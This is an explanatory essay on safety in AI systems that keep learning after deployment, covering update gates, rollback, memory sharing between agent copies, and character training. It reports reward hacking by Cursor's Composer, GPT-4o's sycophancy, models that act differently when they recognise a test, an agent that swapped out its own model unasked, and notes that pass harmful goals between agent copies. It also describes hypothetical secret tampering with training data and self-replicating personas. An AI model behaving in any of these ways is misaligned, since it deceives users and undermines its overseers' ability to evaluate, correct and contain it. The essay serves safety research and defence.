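These methods usually reduce the damage, but none of them rules it out. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every version of a model that an update could produce. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T.$$

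Here $\phi$ scores how badly the model with weights $\theta'$ does on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, $P$ is the distribution the test cases come from, and $\delta$ is the worst average score the developer will accept.

In practice, the region is a box, with a lowest and highest permitted value for each weight. A program passes these ranges through the network to calculate the worst score that any combination of permitted weights could give. It enlarges the box as long as this worst score stays acceptable. If a later update would move a weight outside its range, the program sets that weight to the nearest permitted value.

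The guarantee then has two properties that a continual learner needs. It holds whatever data or training method produced the update, even if an attacker chose the data, and it holds after any number of updates, because the box stays fixed.

However, the proof covers only the average score on one stated property and one distribution of inputs. If the property is that a model wrongly answers at most 10% of a certain kind of harmful request, the proof doesn't identify which requests those are, and they could be the most dangerous ones. It doesn't cover requests in another language unless the distribution included them, and it doesn't cover honesty or any other property that the developer left out. Each further property needs its own region, and the model has to stay where all the regions overlap, which leaves less room to learn.

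The guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong, because a developer can check only a sample of inputs. For a score between 0 and 1, a sample of $N$ independent test cases and a permitted error probability $\beta$, the worst-case average on the sample has to satisfy

$$\hat\phi_N \le \delta - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 test cases and $\beta = 5\%$, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify a failure rate of at most 10%, the developer would need a worst-case failure rate of 6.1% or less on the sample. With 10,000 cases, 8.8% would be enough.

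The bigger obstacle is the size of language models. The calculated ranges become looser with each layer, because the method assumes that every weight could take its worst value at the same time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in a deep network the early layers will be effectively frozen, while the last ones keep some freedom to change. They certified a whole network only for recognising handwritten digits, with two small image-processing layers and one more on top. In their language experiments, they kept the large model fixed and certified a single added layer that classified its output, for example as hate speech or not.

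A safe region can also be too small to be useful. In one digit experiment, a model confined to its region reached an average accuracy of only 20% on its next task. Shaping the region with a little data from that task raised accuracy to 73%. A company could do the same if it knows what its model will have to learn, but often couldn't for an agent that learns from whatever work arrives.

Certified bounds are therefore far from guaranteeing that a chat assistant keeps its refusals while it learns. They might become practical for guardrails first, because classifying inputs with a small added layer is close to what Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested.

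### Testing an update before users rely on it

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already uses a gate for models that learn from their users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how this learning began with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. When users accept or reject suggestions, a training program turns their choices into rewards and updates the weights. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy a new version and collect data for the next step.

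In the post's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and zero for showing nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and the acceptance rate was 28% higher.

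Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes a cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. This is closer to weight-based continual learning than Trajectory's platform is, although Composer does only one kind of work and all its users share the same model.

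In tests that compared versions on real users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often after this training, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also found ways to earn rewards without doing the work. Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by sending invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting such commands as failures.

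Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. This trick was harder to recognise, since careful programmers ask questions too. Nothing in the reward limited how often the model did this, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't stepped in. Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the problem, which suggests that tests before deployment had missed at least its early stages.

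They argue that such tricks are easier to catch in real use than in simulated training, because users who need their work done will complain. This is plausible for broken commands, but the argument fails when users like the faulty behaviour, as happened with an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes that update, released in April 2025, which made GPT-4o flatter users, confirm their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback"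 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

OpenAI made this update deliberately, so it wasn't continual learning, but a system that learned from the same ratings every night could develop the same fault. Before releasing it, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experts talk to the model, checked for serious dangers, and tried the model on a small group of users. The automated test results looked good and the users liked the model. Some experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery specifically, and OpenAI decided to release the update.

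Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement. That commitment would be hard to keep for a system that updates every five hours, because experts couldn't spend days on each version as they can with a model that changes every few months. A company could use automated tests to accept or reject the frequent updates, and require experts to approve one version each week before learning continues.

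A gate also needs to compare each new version of a model with the released checkpoint, not only with the previous version, because small losses can otherwise accumulate unnoticed. A model updated every five hours goes through 144 updates in 30 days. If each update lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, the rate would fall by over 14 points in that time. On a test set of 520 harmful requests, each drop would be about half a request, too little to detect. Comparing every version with the released checkpoint wouldn't make the test more sensitive, but it would reveal the accumulated loss within a few weeks.

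Tests are also less reliable if the model can tell them apart from real work. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, confirmed that the model sometimes recognizes that it is in a fake environment and behaves differently there. The episode concerns tricks for earning reward in training, but the same ability could make a model look better in a gate's tests than it is in use. Releasing each update to a small share of users first would help, because it would test the model on real work.

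A gate works only if updates cannot bypass it. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports a test by the AI lab Irregular in which an agent was asked to fix an application and, without being told to, replaced the model that powered both the application and the agent.

### Returning to an earlier version

If checks miss a harmful update, the company can restore an earlier checkpoint. OpenAI began releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

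OpenAI had an obvious version to return to. A model that updates every five hours could go through 24 versions in the same five days, and the fault might have entered through any of them or built up over several. An engineer could search for the first bad version by testing the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. With 144 versions, this takes at most eight tests if every version after the first bad one also has the fault.

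A company can restore an earlier version of a model only if it has kept a copy. A model with 27 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes, so saving 144 copies a month would take about 8 terabytes. A company could afford that for one shared model, but not for a million users who each have their own. For those users, it would need to store personal changes as small sets of added weights, which it can save cheaply and remove without changing the main model.

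Rollback also discards anything useful the model has learned since the restored version was saved. To recover that learning, the company needs a record of which sessions went into each update. It could then return to the last good version and train again without the data that caused the harm. This record would contain customers' conversations, which the company may have promised to delete, so the company has to decide in advance how long to keep them. Without the record, engineers would be under pressure to leave a faulty model running, because restoring the old one would erase weeks of learning.

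Rolling back a model's weights does not undo its effects on people and other systems. Restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o did not change what users had done on the withdrawn version's advice. Restoring a checkpoint cannot reverse the harm done when an agent sends a payment, deletes a database or emails a customer's address to a stranger, so actions like these need a check when the agent takes them.

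A faulty model can also influence the one that replaces it. If developers accepted its flawed code, the restored assistant will read that code in its next task and may train on it that night. If the agent learns through notes as well as weight updates, the restored model would also read whatever notes the faulty version wrote, including any instruction to stop asking for confirmation. The company should restore the notes and the weights to the same date, and check anything the agent has produced since then before letting it learn from that work. If other agents have learned from the faulty one, the company has to find and restore them as well.

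## Limiting how learning spreads between copies of an agent

When a company restores a faulty agent to an earlier version, other agents may already have learned from it. How many depends on the scope of learning, which is the number of copies that receive a lesson after one copy learns it. The coding assistant's lesson about running tests with the safe option could last for a single session. It could apply only to one developer's assistant, while a colleague's keeps making the mistake. The firm could store it for everyone who works there, or the assistant's maker could pass it to every copy.

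Developers want copies to share what they learn widely because useful discoveries are rare. Suppose 1,000 firms each use one copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of finding a certain fix this month. If the copies learn privately, about ten firms will get the fix. If they share everything, all 1,000 firms will get it as soon as one copy finds it, and the chance that at least one does is $1-0.99^{1000}$, or 99.996%. The same calculation applies to a bad lesson. Sharing without checks would make all 1,000 copies faulty instead of about ten, and the fault would be harder to notice because no unaffected copies would remain for comparison.

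In *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the Aether researchers expect developers to find ways for agents to share text memories. Coding agents that work together on one task can already read the same notes file.

### Mallen's argument about values that spread

Most bad lessons would spread only because somebody built a system that shares lessons. In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Alex Mallen worries about values that give an agent a reason to spread them. Memetic spread means that an idea passes from one mind to another, as a rumour does, and misaligned values are ones that an agent's developers and users would not endorse. Mallen's argument has five premises, and he leaves the fourth mostly implicit.

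1. A copy of an agent sometimes holds a value that concerns the long-term future and that it could serve by gaining influence.
2. The copy can write to something that later copies read or train on.
3. The value gives the copy a reason to make later copies share it. A copy that cares only about finishing its current task has no such reason.
4. Later copies take up some of what they receive.
5. Many values of this kind are dangerous.

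If the premises hold, values that favour long-term influence will be over-represented among those that spread. Suppose one session in 1,000 holds such a value, and half of those sessions leave a note promoting it. Of the other sessions, only one in 1,000 leaves a note promoting any value. A million sessions then produce 500 notes from sessions that hold the value and 999 from the rest, so a value held in 0.1% of sessions accounts for about a third of the notes.

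Whether the value goes on to become common depends partly on scope. If $n$ sessions read each note, a fraction $a$ of them take up the value, and a fraction $w$ of those write a similar note for a new group of sessions, each note leads on average to

$$R = n\,a\,w$$

further notes. With $n=200$, $a=2\%$ and $w=50\%$, $R$ is 2 and the number of new notes doubles each round. If the developer lets only 40 sessions read each note, $R$ falls to 0.4 and the spread dies out after an average of 1.7 notes, counting the first. These figures are invented, but they show how a narrower scope could stop the spread without anyone recognising the value as harmful.

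Mallen imagines an agent that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important in response, but now and then it leaves a prominent note in a memory that people can't read. Later copies build on the note until the concern becomes a lasting aim, strong enough to make them secretly tamper with the training data of future models. Tests before release would miss this because the agent rarely or never acted on the concern then.

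### How well the premises hold

The first premise is the least certain. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that training selects among behaviours more strongly than an agent's text memory does. On this view, if training has not produced a desire for power, selection among notes probably won't either, and developers should expect sloppy work and cheating to spread first. The notes that led Liang and colleagues' agents to skip confirmations fit that prediction, since they spread carelessness rather than a desire for power.

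Mallen replies that an agent at work has more reason to think about influencing later copies than one in training, because it knows they will continue its project, whereas a training exercise ends and leaves almost nothing behind. He accepts that a good record in training lowers the risk. He and the commenter also disagree about which notes would last. The commenter expects notes that produce results quickly to crowd out slower ones, because selecting notes by their effects six months later allows only two rounds of selection a year. Mallen's argument depends less on such rounds, since an agent could promote its values on purpose.

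The second premise is easier to accept. Even without a memory tool, agents read code, documents and messages that other agents have written. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which an attack spread through random paired chats among up to a million agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, but this shows only that they communicated, not that their values changed lastingly.

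*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) tested the third and fourth premises with pairs of sessions. In the first session, a prompt gave an agent a harmful goal that it couldn't yet carry out. In the second, a copy with an ordinary prompt and an unrelated task inherited only the first agent's memory. For example, the first agent's goal was to delete a folder of documentation, but it had no permission to delete files. It left a note, and the second agent, which had permission, deleted the team's only copy of the documentation.

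Across 20 scenarios and the ten fully tested models, when the first agent's prompt stated the goal, the goal passed to the second agent and led to the harmful act in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the prompt described only what the agent cared about, and zero when the prompt was ordinary. The 18% supports the third premise, because those agents worked out for themselves that a note to a later copy would help.

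However, an automated search had chosen the prompts because they produced this behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not how often it would. Das and colleagues also measured only whether the second agent carried out the act, not whether it adopted the value or tried to pass it on. The results provide some evidence about whether agents obey a note, but little about $w$ in the equation above.

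In eight tests, 100 unrelated sessions added their own notes before the original goal was checked again. Five of the goals were still about as effective as at the start. The three that faded were the most harmful, and in one of these cases a later session wrote a warning that the original note was malicious. Sharing can therefore spread corrections as well as faults. Screening the notes and removing the memory tool both reduced the spread but did not stop it.

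Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes something similar outside the laboratory, where people do the spreading. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. The personas in these chats wrote about spirals in mystical terms and encouraged users to post "seeds", short prompts that produce similar personas in other people's chats. Users also saved "spores", files that let a particular persona continue in a new chat or on another company's model. When Lopez tried a few seeds, about half of her attempts worked.

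Lopez found the cases by hand and took no systematic sample, so we can't tell from her account how common they were, or separate the personas' influence from their users' enthusiasm. One commenter compared the phenomenon to Christianity, which people spread because they believe it, and argued that the users' beliefs explain more than any property of the text. Lopez replied that a persona can be parasitic even if its host means well.

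Her cases suggest that the third premise is stronger than the conclusion needs. A persona that happens to produce prompts people like to share will become common whether or not it wants to spread. But this also weakens the argument that what spreads is dangerous, because easily copied ideas need not involve long-term influence. Even when they do, the fifth premise is only that many influence-seeking values are dangerous. An agent might, for example, leave helpful notes because it wants a program to still be easy to maintain in ten years.

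### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A reviewer can read a note, but copies that train on each other's output can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and used a program to discard any answer containing anything else. They then fine-tuned a "student", the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student often said cats when asked for its favourite animal.

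A shared starting point helps to explain this. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\Delta$, where the small change $\Delta$ gives it the trait. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, and the training program measures the gap by squared error, the student's weights change by approximately

$$\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^{\top}J_x\big]\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\|J_x\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

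Here $\eta$ is the step size and $J_x$ describes how the outputs for input $x$ respond to each weight. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait, and the derivation doesn't cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the shared starting point matters, using small models with 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did. Among these, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. When the models started from different weights and were trained on their data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points.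 Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base model, but it is usually far weaker.

Copies of one agent share a base model, which puts them at higher risk of this transfer. The transfer is fragile, though. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when it had the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. A company's copies would often have the same standing instructions, so this limit may offer little protection. The transfer disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of the model's weights instead of a small added set, although Tang and colleagues did find transfer after full training.

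There is less evidence that complicated values pass on this way. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the usual method produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed to transfer the claim that AI is superior to humans. The researchers then developed a stronger method, so these failures don't set a permanent limit. For now, subliminal learning is mainly a reason not to assume that training data is safe just because it passed a filter.

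### What each safeguard costs in lost learning

A developer can make memory private by default, so that each lesson stays with one user or project until somebody approves a wider release. This slows learning most for rare lessons. If an agent does ten tasks a day and a certain software fault appears once in 1,000 tasks, a lone agent takes about 100 days to encounter it, while 100 agents that share their lessons take about one day. Mallen suggests several independent memory banks. With ten banks, a bad lesson would reach a tenth of the copies, and the developer could compare the banks to find it. However, each bank would take ten times as long as a single shared bank to collect rare lessons. Agents could still influence each other through shared documents and code, unless the developer restricted those too.

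Software can also record the session, model version and evidence behind each lesson, along with any earlier lessons it builds on. This helps engineers trace a lesson's effects after it turns out to be bad. It is less useful for spotting a bad lesson in advance because, as Das and colleagues point out, a misaligned agent's note comes from a trusted source. Keeping the record barely reduces what agents learn, but refusing to share any lesson with an incomplete record could exclude useful rules that an agent condensed from hundreds of sessions.

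The company can quarantine a lesson before sharing it. A tester would give the lesson to a fresh copy, compare that copy with one that doesn't have it, and then release the lesson to a small share of users. If a lesson stays useful for 60 days, a 14-day quarantine uses up 23% of that time, and a lesson about a fault that the supplier fixes within ten days would arrive too late to be useful. Urgent corrections would need a faster route, which an attacker or a misaligned agent might try to use.

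The tests must include situations where the lesson could do harm. The note about the documentation folder would look harmless in a test where the agent couldn't delete files. But inherited goals can also affect behavior when the circumstances are unsuitable for the harmful act. In Das and colleagues' experiments, the second agent attempted the act in 32% of such runs, compared with 72% when the circumstances were suitable. For learning through weights, testers should examine the trained student, because reading the numbers it trained on would not reveal a love of cats. Using a student with a different base model would reduce the risk, but a company that wants to improve its existing agent can't easily do that.

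If a bad lesson gets through, the company has to delete it from every copy, along with any lessons that agents derived from it. This means searching memory stores, backups and shared files for notes that contain the lesson. When the lesson is in the weights, the company has to roll the model back and retrain it without the affected data, including data that a faulty copy generated for other copies. A cautious company would lose some good lessons that came from the same source as the bad one. Mallen also proposes clearing memory periodically, which removes faults nobody has found. If an agent needs ten working days to relearn a job, clearing its memory every 100 working days means it spends a tenth of its time relearning.

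Mallen expects other measures to be less burdensome: asking the agent to look for signs of spreading values, repeating safety audits during use, and monitoring it with a copy that has no access to the shared memory. He doesn't include separate memory banks or periodic deletion among them. A monitor without the memory can't pick up values from it, but may fail to understand why an action is harmful. Mallen doesn't measure these burdens, and he calls the risk speculative, so a company might reasonably start with private memory and good records and save frequent deletion for agents with more access.

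### Readable files are easy to copy

*Personality Self-Replication*, by the AI safety writer Egg Syntax, describes a danger that applies especially to learning stored as text. If files define an agent's personality and hold everything it has learned, the agent can copy them and start a new agent that reads them, without stealing any weights. A few hundred kilobytes of notes are far easier to move unnoticed than tens of gigabytes of weights, and the new agent could run on any suitable public model. Lopez's spores already work roughly this way, although people do the copying.

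The Aether researchers, who generally favour text-based learning, accept that it may be more dangerous in this respect. They still worry more about opaque memory that many copies share, because values could spread through it without anyone being able to read them. Their view seems right for agents that stay on a company's own systems, where engineers can search every notes file for suspicious passages. It is less convincing once the files have left those systems, since the company can no longer delete them. Developers who choose readable memory should therefore stop agents from exporting their memory files or starting new agents with them, even though this would make it harder for customers to move an experienced agent to another supplier.

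## Making an agent's values hold up under further learning

Private memory, capped updates and rollback all limit what an agent can learn or pass on. Developers could rely less on these measures if an agent kept the same values whatever it learned.

An agent's values can be stable in two senses. They can survive retraining, so that the agent still acts on them after its weights have changed. They can also survive reflection, so that the agent still wants the same things after thinking about what it wants and perhaps storing its conclusions. Stability in either sense doesn't make the values good.

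In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used the same method to give small open models 11 different personas, including a loving one, one that put the flourishing of humanity first, and a saboteur that hid harmful advice behind a helpful manner. Suppose a company repeated the saboteur's training until the persona survived a year of coding work, then asked the assistant every month whether it wanted to change its principles. The assistant would judge the question by its existing principles, which give it no reason to give up sabotage, so it would pass both tests of stability and still be dangerous.

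Bad behaviour can last in practice too. *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier paper discussed by readers of Aether's post *A list of research directions in character training*, describes deceptive behaviour that persisted through safety training. Durable values are therefore worth having only if the developer got them right or can still correct them.

### How character training works

In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert defines character training as changing a model's weights to give it a stable personality, values and manner by default. A user can also ask a chatbot to adopt a persona, such as a burnt-out employee, but the effect lasts only as long as the instruction does. Anthropic made character training an explicit stage of training in 2024. According to Lambert's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training*, the company later confirmed that it had also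 trained Claude models on a long document about who Claude should be and why.

AI companies don't publish their full methods, but Maiya and colleagues released theirs. It has three stages.

1. Researchers write a constitution, a list of about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's constitution includes a statement that it isn't afraid to tease people gently.
2. A larger "teacher" model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The "student", the model in training, answers the same prompts without the constitution. A training program then teaches the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own.
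3. The student writes about its own character, giving 1,000 answers to each of ten prompts, such as a request for its biography. It also has 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The program fine-tunes it on all 12,000 transcripts.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation. For a prompt $x$, let $y^+$ be the teacher's answer and $y^-$ the student's. Leaving out two stabilising terms, the program minimises

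$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the student's probabilities before training and $\pi_\theta$ its current ones, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The value falls as the teacher's answer becomes more likely relative to the student's old one. Once the gap is wide, the pressure to widen it fades. Nothing in the formula prepares the model for later training that rewards the old answer again.

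Maiya and colleagues measured the result by giving each model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and telling it to adopt one without revealing which. Another model judged which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. Before character training, the rankings of their three base models had an average correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. After training for the same persona, the average correlation was 0.87. The models' scores on common tests of ability did not fall.

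### Does the character survive later fine-tuning?

Maiya and colleagues found that personas they trained into a model's weights withstood hostile prompts better than personas created with a system prompt or by activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. This doesn't show how a year of weight updates would affect those personas, because learning on the job changes the weights that hold the character and a hostile prompt does not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights".

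Results for other parts of safety training are discouraging. Bach and colleagues point out that later fine-tuning often weakens the behaviour that safety training established, even though the new data is usually harmless. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark, TRACE, in which training models on a series of new tasks eroded both their safety and their ability to follow instructions. It also cites Luo and colleagues, who found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 to 7 billion weights.

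These results concern safety and skills, so they don't directly measure how long character lasts. Character could last longer than a habit of refusing, because the third stage of training describes it in thousands of different ways. It could also fade sooner if an agent's work constantly rewards different behavior. Lambert's textbook describes character training as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, and developers shouldn't assume that character survives further learning.

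A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a character-trained model on fifty rounds of office work and comparing its trait ranking after each round with the released version's. If the correlation fell to 0.44, the model would resemble its released version no more closely than three different base models resembled each other before character training.

But the ranking mainly reflects how an agent talks. When someone asked Maiya and colleagues' models where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined in their own styles. After fine-tuning, an agent might still sound caring while telling the user where to buy steroids. The researcher would also have to test what the agent agrees to do.

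### Repeating character training during use

If later learning weakens a model's character, the developer can keep restoring it. In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the Aether researchers suggest that AI companies might require a small amount of character training each day before redeploying a model that learns through its weights. They compare this to a protocol in "Jackson et al. (2026)", apparently Cursor's five-hour cycle for Composer. That post doesn't mention character training, so it shows only that a company can retrain, test and redeploy a model several times a day. A developer could add character training between the update and the tests.

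How much is enough depends on how fast the agent drifts. Suppose each day's work moves its character by $d$, and each evening's character training removes a fraction $r$ of all the drift so far. Over time, the drift just before each correction settles at

$$x^* = \frac{d}{r}.$$

If each day's work moves the agent's character by one point and each day's training removes 20% of the accumulated drift, the agent stays within five points of its released character. If the training removes only 2%, the drift grows to about 50 points. Real drift won't follow this simple rule, but the same small amount of training could work for one job and fail for another with stronger incentives to drift.

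The company also has to decide which model writes the training transcripts. In Maiya and colleagues' method, the model being trained describes its own character. An agent that had drifted towards flattery might describe itself as warm and encouraging, and training on that description would strengthen the flattery. The released checkpoint should write the transcripts instead, because testers have examined it.

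The training takes little computing if all users share one model. Suppose the company uses a tenth of Maiya and colleagues' 12,000 transcripts each day, at 1,000 tokens each, on a model with 27 billion weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about $2\times10^{17}$ in all. A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would finish in about eight minutes.

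With private learning, where each user has their own weights, a company with a million users would need about 5,600 of these chips running around the clock. At $2 per chip per hour, that comes to about $8 per user per month, which is a lot for a product that might cost $20.

Checking the results would take more human effort. According to Anthropic's 2024 description, quoted by Lambert, character training relied on researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Researchers can't do that every evening. Training that restores the agent's old manner could also undo some of what it learned at work that day.

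Repeated training might also hide a problem without removing it. Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans describes an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing harmful seafood recipes with normal recipes. The resulting model generally behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts. A coding agent given daily training in good character might similarly behave well in every conversation about ethics but badly in the kind of codebase where it learned to cut corners. The company should therefore test the agent in realistic copies of its work.

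Some changes to an agent's values are deliberate. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), another survey, notes that new regulations, shifting cultural norms and newly discovered faults can all require corrections. It describes a training objective that, without an optional memory term, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}^{(t)}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t}).$$

The first term measures how badly the model meets today's preferences, and the second measures how far it has moved from earlier versions that behaved well. A large $\lambda$ makes the agent's values harder to change, whether the change comes from the pressures of a job or from a developer correcting an old mistake. If a company finds that training on its constitution made the agent too deferential, it has to change the earlier versions used as the reference as well as the new training data, or the second term will keep pulling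 the agent back toward deference.

### When many values become one

Even if job training doesn't change an agent's character, the agent might reorganise it. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader value. He compares this to how Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His main human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring primarily about maximising welfare. This gives them clear answers where ordinary intuitions conflict, but some of those answers strike most people as wrong.

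The coding assistant from earlier might have separate habits of asking before it deletes data, sends a payment or emails a customer. All three habits fit the principle "get permission for anything that can't be undone", but they also fit "avoid anything that could bring a complaint". Both principles explain everything the assistant has done so far, so its record can't show which one it has adopted. They lead to different behavior when it is about to make an irreversible change that nobody will notice, because only the first principle gives it a reason to ask.

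In Ngo's examples, an advanced AI agent that values obedience and human morality might end up trying to do what people would have wanted in some ideal setting, but one that values emotional connection with people or appearing trustworthy might come to value influence over them.

He describes a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, by which he means preserving existing values and goals. A rough way to write it is that the agent moves to the values $V$ with the lowest

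$$K(V)+\lambda\,D(V,V_0),$$

where $K$ measures how complicated the values are, $D$ how far they depart from the current values $V_0$, and $\lambda$ how strongly the agent resists change. Ngo expects early advanced systems to be more conservative than people, if anything, because human brains are smaller and learn from less data, so people have more need of simple principles. People don't systematise everything either. Few feel an urge to derive their taste in food from one principle.

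Values can also become narrower, a process Ngo calls value concretisation. If an agent that wants resources spends a long time in training where money is the only resource, it may end up wanting only money. This narrowing could sometimes make an agent safer. If an agent behaves well only to serve a hidden aim, and that aim hardly ever affects what it does, the agent might lose the aim and keep the good behaviour.

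Scientists prefer simpler theories in physics partly because they tend to predict new data better. The comparison with values is limited because no data can show that an untidy set of values is mistaken. An agent could hold ten principles forever and settle conflicts between them case by case. Systematisation will happen only if training favours simpler values or something makes the agent think about its values and want to simplify them.

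### Why a learning agent might reconsider its goals

The Aether researchers expect agents to reflect on their own goals. An agent on a long project has to ask whether its intermediate goals are worth pursuing, for example whether to finish rewriting a module that the company may soon drop. The researchers list four things that could lead an agent with this habit to question its most basic goals too.

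First, an agent's values can conflict. Developers commonly want an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest, but it will eventually receive a request for which it can't be all three. The agent might resolve the conflict by ranking one of these values above the others.

Unfamiliar situations could have the same effect. If nobody has said what they want, an agent has to work out which goals people would endorse in order to follow instructions. Agents will face such situations more often as companies leave them to work alone for longer.

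A change in beliefs can also change values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He reasoned that there is then no sharp boundary between a person's future self and other people, so it makes no sense to care greatly about one and not at all about the others. An AI system that values conscious welfare might similarly decide that consciousness, as people usually understand it, doesn't exist. It could then carry on as before, attach the value to something else, or conclude that nothing matters.

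Finally, developers may ask an agent to reflect on its values. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude can reach a reflective equilibrium, in which Claude has thought carefully about its core values and endorses them.

A model without memory can also reach new conclusions about its goals, but they disappear when the session ends. A learning agent can save them in its notes or weights, and shared memory could spread them to other copies. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a lasting conclusion about its basic goals in each session. With 20 sessions a day, the chance that it has done so at least once after 500 days is $1-0.9999^{10000}$, or about 63%. A tester who watched 100 sessions before release would have had about a 1% chance of seeing it happen.

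### Two reasons it might not matter

One objection is that agents may reflect only on their methods, not their goals. A person can spend a career finding better ways to build bridges without asking whether bridges are worth building, and developers can train agents to accept instructions without questioning their purpose. *Will AI be able to rethink its goals* observes that current language models can discuss and weigh goals much as people do, but don't yet deliberate on their own initiative about matters unrelated to their task.

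This seems right for much office work, since repairing a test suite, for example, raises no deep questions. It is less reassuring for an agent that runs a project for months on vague instructions, because its methods and goals become hard to tell apart. An agent told to "keep customers happy" has to decide whether that includes giving false answers to customers who would be happier with them. If it saves its decision as a general rule, it has changed its goal, even though it was only trying to do its job.

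The other objection is that agents will reflect, but their good values may survive it. An agent judges any proposed change by the values it has now. If it cares about honesty and sees that a new principle would lead it to lie, it will reject the principle. The Aether researchers find it plausible that reflection would never dramatically override good motivations that training had instilled deeply enough.

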